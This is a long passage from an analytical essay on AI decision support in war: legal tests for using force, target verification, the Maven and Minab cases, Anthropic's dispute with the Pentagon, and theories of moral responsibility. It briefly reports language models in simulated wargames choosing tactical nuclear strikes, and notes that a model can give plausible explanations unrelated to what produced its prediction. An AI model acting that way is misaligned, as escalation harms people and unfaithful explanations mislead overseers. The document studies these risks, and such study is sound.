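Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. This conclusion should still hold when his numbers, which are for general-purpose models from 2025, are out of date. When the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven, the official in charge compared the new models by speed and by what users liked. Running a benchmark like Drinkall's on the old and new models would have shown whether the change affected which targets the software tended to propose.

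The benchmark doesn't cover the mistake behind the best-documented recent disaster, in which the official record was wrong about what the Minab school was. Drinkall had to know which targets were civilian to score a model's choices, so a model with a perfect score on civilian objects could still have listed the school as a target. He doesn't claim to predict how specially adapted military systems behave. Such a system might refuse any target on a no-strike list, which would remove many of the breaches he counted, but it would protect the school only if somebody had put it on the list.

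### From player to adviser

Payne and Drinkall both let the models make the decisions. An adviser lays out choices for someone else, and a model may behave differently in that role. A model that never concedes as a player might still include a concession in a list of five options if an official asked for a full range. But it might describe the concession so unattractively that nobody would pick it.

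Simulated players also have nothing to lose. When Gemini chooses nuclear war, no one dies and the next game starts afresh. The same is true for human players in a wargame, but a human adviser to a real president could die in the enemy's retaliation. A model's advice can still reflect the horror of nuclear war, since its training text is full of it, and the reasoning that Payne published does show concern about the targets of a strike. Despite this concern, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games.

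Participants in the aircraft task had no reason to prefer one answer. But a president who has promised to be tough, or who badly wants to avoid a war, may follow a machine that agrees and ignore one that doesn't. Seen alone, following the machine would look like automation bias, and ignoring it would look like algorithm aversion. Unlike the cadets, presidents also have staff who can question the advice, but those staff may know what the president hopes to hear.

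A more direct test would put officials and a model in the same exercise. Several teams would receive identical files on a crisis. Some would also get a model's assessment containing a known error, some a correct assessment, and some none. Researchers would then compare the teams' decisions. They could also vary one sentence of the model's instructions, such as a deadline, to see how much the model's sensitivity to deadlines affected the officials' decisions. Hughes and colleagues' exercise with British officials had some of these elements, but it used an imaginary classifier and concerned election security.

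Designers of such a test would need invented crises, or secret ones whose outcome never became public. They could not reuse the 2002 intelligence on Iraq, because the officials know the outcome and the model's training data covers it extensively. They would also have to write the model's instructions as a real staff would, since a model instructed to win may give different advice from one instructed to find ways out of the crisis.

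## What law and policy require

The law on using force binds states and, for some crimes, individuals, but not software. The legal question is therefore whether a leader or commander who relied on machine advice still did what the law required. One body of law governs whether a state may use force, and another governs how its forces fight. The two apply independently, so a state fighting a lawful war of self-defence can still break the rules on how to fight, and careful targeting doesn't make a war of aggression lawful.

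### When a state may use force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against other states. The main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Self-defence must also be necessary, meaning no peaceful option would work, and proportionate, meaning the response goes no further than needed to defeat the attack. A state that acts in self-defence must immediately report it to the Security Council.

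Warning models matter most to a state that expects an attack but has not yet suffered one. Deeks and colleagues review the old dispute over whether such a state may strike first. On the strictest view, it must wait until it is attacked. Many governments and scholars accept force against an imminent attack. They often cite the test that Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, set out in 1842, under which the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no choice of means and no time to deliberate. Others would let a state act in the "last feasible window of opportunity", particularly when the threat comes from cyber operations or weapons of mass destruction.

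Each test needs a different prediction. Suppose a model puts the chance of an attack within the next year at 90 per cent. If that probability is spread evenly across the year, the chance of an attack in the coming week is under 2 per cent, which would hardly count as an emergency under Webster's test. Under the window test, the state also has to know when its last chance to stop the attack will pass, and a model trained to predict attacks may have no information about that. Necessity depends on whether talks or sanctions might work, which the 90 per cent figure doesn't show. Passing the 60 per cent threshold in the earlier first-strike calculation wouldn't make a strike lawful.

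### What a model could contribute

Deeks and colleagues see possible uses for machine learning at each step. One model might estimate how likely certain preparations are to lead to an attack. Another might compare force with other responses, and a third might recommend hitting a command centre instead of a missile site because that would stop the attack more effectively. Deeks and colleagues think these tools could prompt political and military leaders to weigh the harms of false positives and false negatives, as health officials routinely do. A leader who saw such an analysis would probably consider more alternatives than one who saw a single recommendation.

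Armed attacks are hard to predict from past cases because the world has recognised relatively few since 1945, and they differ so much that one may be a poor guide to the next. Governments also bluff. Iraq massed troops near Kuwait in 1990 and then invaded, but when it moved troops towards the border again later in the decade, it did not invade. A model trained on the first case could easily have predicted a second invasion.

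Legal tests are also hard to turn into code, because the meanings of "necessary" and "proportionate" are contested and a programmer has to choose one for each. Proportionality here compares the overall harm to the other state with the aims of the defence, so adding up the expected damage from each strike isn't enough. Deeks and colleagues expect states to train their models on different historical examples depending on how willing they are to use force. A model trained on a government's own past claims of self-defence would tend to repeat that government's view of the law, yet it would look to a leader like an independent check on that view.

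An enemy can exploit the model too. Deeks and colleagues describe an attacker that routes a cyberattack through a third country's infrastructure and adds faked communications, hoping the victim's software will attribute the attack to that country. The victim might then meet every legal test except correctly identifying its attacker. For defences that must respond faster than people can, they recommend that the automatic response do only the minimum needed to halt the attack and alert a human, and that political and military leaders decide on any wider counter-attack.

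### Predictions that nobody can explain

Many models learn how much weight to give each input, and even their developers may not be able to say what those weights mean. A leader who receives only "90 per cent" can't tell whether that figure is based mainly on troop movements, an informant or chatter on social media. Officials therefore can't supply context that the model lacked or notice what it missed. They may also be afraid to overrule it, because wrongly ignoring a warning of war could have such severe consequences.

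The state may then have trouble defending its decision to the Security Council, its allies and its own public. Deeks and colleagues doubt that any of them would accept "We went to war because the computer told us to." In rare cases a state must also persuade the International Court of Justice, which has set a demanding standard. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the United States argued that it had attacked Iranian oil installations in self-defence, in one instance after a mine damaged an American warship. Other mines in the area had Iranian serial numbers. The judges still called the evidence of Iran's responsibility "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the claim. A probability from a model nobody could explain would have been weaker evidence than the serial numbers.

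Deeks and colleagues want models to report the information behind an estimate, such as satellite images of troops and stockpiled weapons, along with the other state's behaviour in similar circumstances. This would help, and it also suggests that an unexplained prediction becomes a legal problem mainly when the government has little other evidence. If the images show crews fuelling missiles, a government can present them without explaining the model that found them, just as it need not explain how an informant knew where to look.

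Human reasoning can be opaque as well. Deeks and colleagues point out that a well-documented model might provide a clearer account than an official who cites "experience" or "intuition". But the account has to describe what produced the estimate. A language model asked to explain its prediction of an attack can generate plausible reasons that had little effect on the prediction, and a government that repeated those reasons to the Security Council would unknowingly mislead the Council.

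### What Congress sees

Domestic law can add a further check. Under the US War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities and report to it within 48 hours of doing so. Without authorisation from Congress, the president must end the operation 60 days after that report is due, with up to 30 more days for a safe withdrawal. Presidents of both parties have questioned whether Congress can bind them in this way.

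The report has to explain the circumstances that made the operation necessary, its legal basis, and its expected scope and duration. The resolution doesn't specifically require the president to attach the underlying intelligence or to disclose that a model produced some of it. A campaign as fast as the one in Iran could also be well advanced before the 60-day deadline. Members of Congress who want to test the intelligence have to do so before the first strikes or just after them, when they depend on what the administration chooses to show them.

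Deeks and colleagues worry that opaque algorithms would weaken parliaments further. But legislators could ask useful questions without understanding a model's internal workings, such as how many of its past alarms were false and whether any evidence for the latest alarm came from a separate source.

### Verifying a target

Commanders choosing targets work under different rules. The best known are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. The same article requires an attack on an unlawful target to be called off. Planners must also not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 52 requires them to presume that a place such as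 a school or a house is not in military use when there is doubt.

The United States has never ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Since 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual has also told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Software can easily weaken this presumption, because a database entry or a model's label counts as information. A reviewer who sees "naval facility" on the screen may feel that no doubt remains.

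The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, commissioned the study *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* from Arthur Holland Michel. In its observations on the study, the ICRC says that people must make the legal judgements, though they may use software to inform them. Commanders have to assess information from all the sources available to them, and a system that finds more information can help them comply. But the ICRC says that relying on one system's output alone to decide whether an object is a lawful target is "unlikely to satisfy this obligation".

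That standard is harder to apply to a platform like Maven, where several feeds may have copied the same old database entry. The ICRC wants users to be able to challenge an output and check it against another source. To do that, a reviewer has to know where the description came from as well as how many sources agree with it.

Governments generally understand "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. If a mobile launcher is about to fire, there may be time for only a minute's check. When a building has been on a target list for years, any shortage of time comes from the commander's own schedule. Staff can examine recent satellite images in the weeks before a surprise attack without giving it away, even if planners can reasonably argue that the attack can't wait once it is due to begin. The ICRC notes that militaries already recognise "tactical patience"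 as a way to reduce civilian casualties, and warns that faster decisions can prevent a proper analysis.

### Honest and reasonable mistakes

Careful verification sometimes fails, and lawyers disagree about what follows. A commander might attack a school, believing it to be a barracks, after doing everything feasible to check. On one view, neither the commander nor the state broke the law, because the mistake was honest and reasonable. The most lenient view requires only that the belief was honest. On a stricter view, the law forbids attacks on civilian objects whatever the attacker believed, so the state committed a breach, and the mistake matters only to whether anyone deserves punishment. The dispute matters most to victims, because if there was no breach, the state has no legal duty to compensate them for one.

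Machine advice makes it harder to judge whether a commander acted reasonably. In the earlier illustration based on Maven's published accuracy, a careful reviewer removed most of the wrong detections. A commander who knew this and skipped the review could hardly call the resulting mistakes reasonable. A commander who had heard only that the software passed its tests would have a better defence, although a reasonable officer might be expected to ask what the tests covered.

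The law is also unsettled on how far to combine what different officials knew when judging whether a mistake was reasonable. The officer who approved the target in Minab may have had no way to know about the analyst's note, which never reached the official database. But a state would find it harder to call its mistake reasonable when one of its employees had the right answer.

### Liability for a good-faith error

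A state is responsible for what its officials do in their official roles, even when they exceed their orders. Deeks and colleagues argue that the same applies when a state delegates a task to an algorithm, since it could otherwise escape its obligations through automation. In 2018 they also wrote that a state must exercise due diligence, which includes testing a model, assessing its limits and supervising its use. Because this duty concerns the process, a state that has taken these steps may still make a wrong decision without being responsible for a breach.

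In her contribution to *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a set of policy briefs that Erskine submitted to the UN Secretary-General, Deeks has since described a standard for errors in the resort to force that sounds stricter. An error would probably be a wrongful act unless the state had made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or had another recognised excuse. Poor training, poisoned data and unexpected interactions between two countries' systems could all cause such errors. Deeks calls the law here "nascent". Mistake isn't on the International Law Commission's standard list of excuses, which includes consent and events beyond a state's control, so a government would have to show that the rule on self-defence itself allows for mistakes.

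Individual liability requires much more than a mistake.

| Form of liability | What a prosecutor or claimant must show | Likely result after a good-faith error |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | A state's conduct broke an international obligation | Possible breach, but lawyers dispute the effect of a reasonable mistake |
| War crime of attacking civilians | The attacker meant to hit civilians, or in some courts was reckless | Usually no crime |
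| Command responsibility | Subordinates committed a crime that a superior knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish | Usually nothing for the superior to answer for |
| Crime of aggression | A person able to direct the state's actions took part in a manifest violation of the UN Charter | Usually no crime if the leader honestly misunderstood the facts |

Command responsibility depends on a crime by someone else, which makes it hard to apply to an officer who fielded a bad system. If the analyst, the targeteer and the pilot all believed that a school they attacked was a barracks, none of them committed the crime that the doctrine requires. The computer program didn't commit it either, because a program isn't a subordinate who can commit a crime or be punished for one.

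The crime of aggression applies only to people who can direct a state's political or military action, so it excludes nearly everyone who prepares intelligence. A prosecutor at the International Criminal Court must also prove that an accused leader knew the facts that made the war unlawful. A president who sincerely believed a false warning of attack would probably lack that knowledge. A president who asked a model for reasons to attack and ignored the caveats in its answer would have a weaker defence, but it would be hard to prove what the president believed.

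The Belgrade embassy bombing shows how these limits combine. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia concluded that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to pursue senior leaders, because another agency had given them wrong information. Each conclusion is reasonable by itself, but together they leave a gap in accountability whenever someone makes an error early in the process and everyone after them trusts it. The United States did pay compensation for the deaths and the damaged building.

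Good faith has limits, because judges at the same tribunal held that attacking civilians "wilfully" could include attacking them recklessly. Under that standard, an officer who knew that a target list was badly out of date and ordered the strikes without checking it might be criminally liable. According to CNN's sources, something close to this happened before the strike on Minab, though a warning about a whole list is weaker evidence of recklessness than a warning about one building. Military discipline can also punish ordinary negligence, which these international crimes mostly don't cover, but it depends on the armed forces' willingness to investigate themselves.

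### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

The United States' policy on military autonomy is better known than its rules on intelligence software. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It covers autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that a person has selected. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Deeks and colleagues note that the 2012 version excluded autonomous systems for cyber operations.

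A program that cues targets for an operator can fall under the directive when it is part of a weapon system. A separate platform that labels buildings, ranks them and sends a list to headquarters mostly falls outside it, because a person later selects the target and another system delivers the weapon. The laws of war, targeting doctrine and general policies on testing software govern that platform. So a drone that picks its own target may need approval from several senior officials, while software that recommends a thousand targets for people to approve may not need any comparable review.

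On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy that called for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". He ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch wrote in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. That may overstate the change, because in a June 2026 letter to the armed services committees, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still quoted the requirement as part of the Pentagon's directive. Even if the directive's text is unchanged, the strategy could still affect how strictly officials apply it.

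According to the same letter, federal law doesn't clearly prevent AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing a human target without real human control. If so, the main safeguard is Pentagon policy, which a defence secretary can change. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) still accepts a serious case for autonomy in military systems, including for decision support, because software can process far more information than any human team can.

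The most specific American text on AI in intelligence analysis is a framework that the Biden White House issued in October 2024. It barred agencies from issuing reports based solely on AI output without a clear warning to readers, and from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the system had been rigorously tested and trained staff oversaw its use. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of his predecessor's AI policies, and a president can replace such a framework without asking Congress. So it is safer to treat the framework as an example of what a rule could say than as a guide to what agencies must do now.

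Even at full strength, the rule on warnings would have been easy to avoid, because an analyst who added a paragraph to a machine's draft could say the report was no longer based "solely" on AI. Directive 203 is harder to avoid because it applies to the finished product, whatever tools the analyst used. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain their uncertainty, and a model's output is a poor basis for an assessment if nobody can do this for it.

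### International pledges

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is broader than Directive 3000.09. It covers military AI in general, including systems that support decisions. More than 50 states have endorsed it. They agreed that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, that militaries should test systems for well-defined purposes, and that training should reduce the risk of automation bias. These commitments are sensible but not legally binding, and no outside body checks whether governments keep them.

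The first version, from February 2023, also called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. The version endorsed by states in November 2023 left this out. The United States, Britain and France had already committed to this in 2022. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

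The difference in wording matters for intelligence. If a model wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president decides alone to retaliate, a human has still controlled the decision, which satisfies what Biden and Xi agreed. The earlier wording would also require human control over the warning. In another of the briefs that Erskine submitted, Benjamin Zala recommends extending risk assessments to early-warning intelligence, including that of allies without nuclear weapons. He would also limit what governments use AI-assisted warnings for, giving priority to tasks such as verifying arms control agreements and working out how to evade an attack. A false alarm that makes a submarine change course does far less damage than one that leads to a launch.

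### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a supplier could set limits beyond those in law. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In autumn 2025, officials asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

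Anthropic gave a different reason for each. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI made it possible to do things that existing law was not written to address. The company said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

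The first reason resembles a manufacturer's warning about the limits of a product. The second is a view about what the law ought to be, so it is more open to the Pentagon's main objection, that elected governments, not companies, should make such decisions. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei on 24 February, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position on practical grounds, arguing that a military can't plan with confidence if the maker of an essential system keeps control over lawful uses of it. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

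Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, while Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing business with it. Maven was still using Claude when the war with Iran began the next day.

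Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because officials had relied on two different statutes. On 27 August the federal court in California ruled mostly in its favour. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded its powers under one of the statutes. Officials had first argued that Anthropic could get into its models after delivery, but they backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Their remaining argument was that they couldn't trust a company that was increasingly hostile in the press. The court also accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers.

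The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In an April order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), its judges wrote that Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses had prompted the designation. They declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI technology during a war. On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

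Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Until the full court decides, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems, while the California ruling rejects the wider penalties.

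Neither of the disputed restrictions covered decision support. Anthropic's own terms allowed Claude to summarise reports and help staff prioritise targets, as long as its use didn't amount to autonomous warfare. Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce the limits and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Commanders in Iran would probably have received much the same target lists even if Anthropic had won the argument in February.

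An "any lawful use" clause leaves the law and the military's own policies as the only limits on a model's use. That is reasonable where the law is specific, but there is little law on how much testing targeting software needs or what a reviewer must see before approving a recommendation. In her policy brief, Deeks suggests more helpful contract terms, under which suppliers would give a defence ministry a good view of a system's data, training and limitations. A commander with that information would be better able to verify a target and to show afterwards that any mistake had been reasonable.

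### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that investigates human rights but can't send bills to the floor, held a hearing on these issues. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed decision-support systems as well as autonomous targeting. The five witnesses included Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

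Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, described militaries bringing AI into decisions about whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh harm to civilians. Most of that work takes place before a commander approves anything. Three months later, witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves less time to intervene, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

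The hearing could not produce a law. The most relevant bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), dates from 8 June, so it wasn't a response to the hearing. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still setting out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians, in *Questions for Congress*.

A statute that required only human approval would change little, because commanders already approve the targets that Maven recommends. Congress could instead require a record of what the approving officer saw, including the date of the newest image, the origin of the target's description and the known error rate of any model involved. Officers might complete this record as quickly as they now accept a label, but after a mistaken strike, investigators would at least know what information the officer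 had.

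## Who answers for advice shaped by an algorithm

Command responsibility and other forms of legal liability seldom apply to someone who made an honest mistake. Moral responsibility is broader and includes both blame and answerability, which are easy to confuse. People deserve blame only if they did wrong, but they can be answerable, meaning that they owe others an account of what happened, even if nobody did wrong. For example, a hospital director may have to explain a death to a family without deserving any blame.

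### Control, knowledge and duty

People usually deserve blame only if they had some control over what happened, knew the relevant facts, and had a duty to act. Ignorance excuses people only if they are not at fault for it. A driver who didn't know the brakes were worn can still deserve blame for skipping the inspection.

Machine advice leaves people's duties mostly unchanged but weakens their control and knowledge, in ways that depend on their role. An analyst can read the reports that a model ranked highly, but not the thousands it ranked low, and has little control over what others do with the finished assessment. A commander can stop a strike but may know the target only as a label, a score and a point on a map. A head of government has the most control, including the power to wait, but usually knows the least about the evidence and may not know that part of it came from a model.

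The people who can stop a strike often don't know that the advice behind it is weak, even when others without that authority do. This happened in the Belgrade bombing, which involved no machine learning. A model makes the problem worse because even the analyst may be unable to explain the model's output.

### A strike on a false forecast

In an invented case, a forecasting model gives an 85 per cent probability that a neighbouring state will attack within three days. The neighbour says it is holding an exercise. An analyst writes that nobody has tested the model on exercises of this size. A duty officer, who has four minutes to decide and sees only the probability, confirms the alert. The head of intelligence reads the analyst's warning but leaves it out of a one-page summary. The prime minister asks whether the model is reliable, hears that it passed its tests, and two hours later orders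 a strike on a missile base. The strike kills sixty people, and documents later prove that the neighbour was only holding an exercise.

Two other people played a part months earlier. A developer at the company that built the model wrote a note in the manual about the gap in testing. An official who installed the model read the manual but chose a display that shows the probability without the note.

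| Person | Power to prevent the strike | Knew of the gap in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Could refuse or wait | No |
| Head of intelligence | Could pass on the warning | Yes |
| Duty officer | Could hold the alert briefly | No |
| Analyst | Could only write the warning | Yes |
| Installing official | Could have put the note on the screen | Yes |
| Developer | Could have tested more or delayed the sale | Yes |

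Any fault lies in how these people dealt with doubts they had or should have had. The false forecast alone doesn't show that anyone did wrong, because even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong about 3 times in 20 when it gives a probability of 85 per cent.

A real inquiry would rarely have such clear documents. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) compares advice on going to war with secret codes. When a code fails, the enemy reads the messages and acts on them. But when a leader acts on a warning and strikes first, nobody can observe what the other side would have done otherwise, which may be the best evidence of whether the warning was right. Such advice is therefore "near-impossible to falsify".

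### The person who decides

On the simplest view, a prime minister who orders the use of force is fully responsible for it. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that the burden must stay "with the humans who decide when and how force is used". Even a justified decision to harm people leaves what Filler calls a moral remainder, which leaders can't pass to a machine. They can't escape it by banning the software either, because refusing AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may also be an abdication of responsibility.

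Military officials also stress that a human makes the decision. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) quotes Admiral Cooper of Central Command as saying that "the final decision is always made by a human". David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site.

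A leader can make a decision freely and still be badly informed. The prime minister in the invented case did so by relying on a summary that hid the main reason for doubt. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that current oversight keeps a human in the loop only in name, and that incentives, automation bias, political resistance to accountability and the systems' opacity undermine it.

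That reduces the prime minister's blame without removing it. The prime minister had three days to act on the forecast and could have asked in a minute what the tests had covered. Had there been only ten minutes to decide, the prime minister would deserve less blame but would be just as answerable for the deaths. More than one person can be fully responsible for the same outcome, as when two people push a car off a cliff together. If a government holds only the leader responsible, the head of intelligence has no reason to handle the next warning differently.

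### Whether a gap opens

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a responsibility gap, where a machine contributes to a harm but no person seems to meet the conditions for blame, because the manufacturer can't predict what the machine will do after learning and the operator can't control it. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He concluded that the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine itself could not fairly be held responsible for a war crime the weapon committed. He thought using such weapons would be wrong, since fighting justly requires that someone be responsible for the deaths.

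The invented case has some of these features. The developer couldn't have predicted this particular forecast, the prime minister couldn't see how the model had reached it, and punishing a model makes no sense. But Sparrow was writing about weapons that choose their own targets, whereas here several people read the forecast, summarised it and acted on it. They could know that errors would happen without predicting this one, and they should have taken precautions.

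Khomkhunsorn (2025) argues in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* that AI creates a gap in accountability but not in culpability, or blameworthiness. This fits the case well, because the people who failed are easy to identify, yet it is hard to find anyone who can explain to the bereaved why the model gave 85 per cent.

There would be a true gap in blame only if none of these failures had happened. Suppose the developer had tested the model on large exercises, the warning system had worked, other sources had agreed, and the forecast was one of the unlucky 3 in 20. Sixty people would be dead and nobody would deserve blame, though the government would still owe the families an explanation. The same thing can happen when a careful human analyst is wrong, so the machine hasn't created this gap.

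### Many hands and the nearest operator

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Everyone in the invented case could truthfully say their part was small.

Thompson wanted to judge officials individually, by what each contributed and could have foreseen, rather than conclude that nobody was responsible. One person's blame doesn't shrink because others share it, so it would be absurd to divide sixty deaths among six people and hold each responsible for ten. If the prime minister would have waited after hearing the warning, the head of intelligence made the whole difference by leaving it out, whatever the others did.

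Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. In the invented case, this would be the duty officer, whose name is on the confirmation. The opposite mistake is to blame the machine. An article on AIhub argues that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" draws scrutiny away from the human decisions about its training, permissions and use.

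Operators are sometimes careless, and an officer who had an hour to spare but confirmed alerts without reading them would deserve blame. Elish's idea describes where blame tends to go and doesn't settle who deserves it. But it is a good reason to ask, before accepting an official finding of human error, how much time and information the operator had.

### Taking on responsibility in advance

In *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, the political scientist Mitja Sienknecht proposes assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong. Under "proxy responsibility", one actor takes responsibility for the decisions of another actor or machine that can't bear it itself. To make this possible, the state would set up an AI oversight body of experts in technology, law and ethics, as well as developers, decision-makers and people from civil society. The body would sit within the military's structure,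 have strong links to political and legal institutions, and advise on decisions to resort to force.

In the invented case, a named member of this body might have approved the model for attack warnings and agreed to answer for its errors. That person would have had months to read the manual instead of two hours, and a good reason to read it carefully. They might have found the gap in testing before the crisis.

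It is less clear that people can become responsible for something just by agreeing to be. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* argues that a speech act, such as a public declaration, can make someone answerable but not liable to blame or punishment. Something similar already happens in politics when a minister answers to parliament for a mistake by an official they never met.

Naming an oversight body as the proxy responsible for a model is redundant if the body knew about the model's weakness and could have withdrawn it, because it was then responsible anyway. Otherwise, the body is a scapegoat appointed in advance, and the prime minister can say that it approved the model. In *Proxy Responsibility for AI-based Decisions in the Resort-to-Force* (2025), Sienknecht describes proxies as substitutes for "the missing human actor". That suits automated self-defence better than advice,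 where no human actor is missing. The body would do the most good if it had the power to withdraw a model, which a purely advisory body lacks, and if its approval never excused the leader.

### Developers and integrators

Müller and colleagues divide the people around a military AI system into developers, who build it; integrators, who fit it into an organisation's existing equipment and procedures; and users, who act on its output. Project managers, lawyers and interface designers can all be integrators, and the official who chose the display in the invented case is one. In their 2025 draft, they observe that people commonly blame a failure on "design faults" or "user error", which overlooks the integrators.

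The clearest example Müller and colleagues give doesn't involve AI. In 2025, senior American officials used the messaging app Signal to discuss an imminent operation in Yemen and accidentally included a journalist, whose number an automatic contact update had saved under someone else's name. The encryption worked, but nobody had checked how the app would behave on an ordinary phone. Müller and colleagues think trained integrators would have noticed the problem.

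One argument against holding developers and integrators responsible is that they work long before a crisis, can't foresee every use of a system, and don't choose to start wars. Another is that it could give leaders more people to blame. Palantir has said that it isn't responsible for the data its customers put into Maven, and a customer could reply that it relied on Palantir's design.

Settling the duties beforehand would help with both problems. Chiodo, Müller and Sienknecht recommend minimum standards for developers and integrators, and clear rules on who is accountable when something goes wrong. If a rule had required every forecast to appear with the model's known limits, the integrator's choice of display would have been a clear breach of duty rather than a poor decision that many people might have made.

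In the invented case, the head of intelligence deserves the most blame, as the only person who had both the warning and the prime minister's attention. The prime minister deserves some blame for not asking about the tests, and is answerable for the strike in any case. The integrator also deserves some blame. The developer deserves little because it disclosed the gap. The duty officer perhaps deserves none, and the analyst deserves none. The theories conflict less than they seem to, because several of them concern different failures in the same case.

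### Restraint and the sense of tragedy

Machine advice may also change how willing a leader is to use force. Erskine describes two such risks. The first is misplaced responsibility, the reassuring illusion that the software can bear responsibility in people's place. The second is predicted permissibility, in which the software reduces a complex judgement about whether a war is justified to a single answer that looks certain. In the invented case, "85 per cent" could make the prime minister feel that the moral and legal questions were settled, although the figure is not an answer to either. Erskine and Miller add that fluent language models strengthen the first illusion, because users who credit the models with judgement may also think the models can bear responsibility, which lets leaders "off the moral hook".

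In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) argues that leaders need a sense of tragedy, an awareness that foresight is limited, uncertainty is permanent and unconstrained ambition is dangerous. He examines two principles from the ethics of war that seem well suited to calculation: that a state shouldn't go to war without a reasonable prospect of success, and that it should avoid limited strikes likely to escalate.

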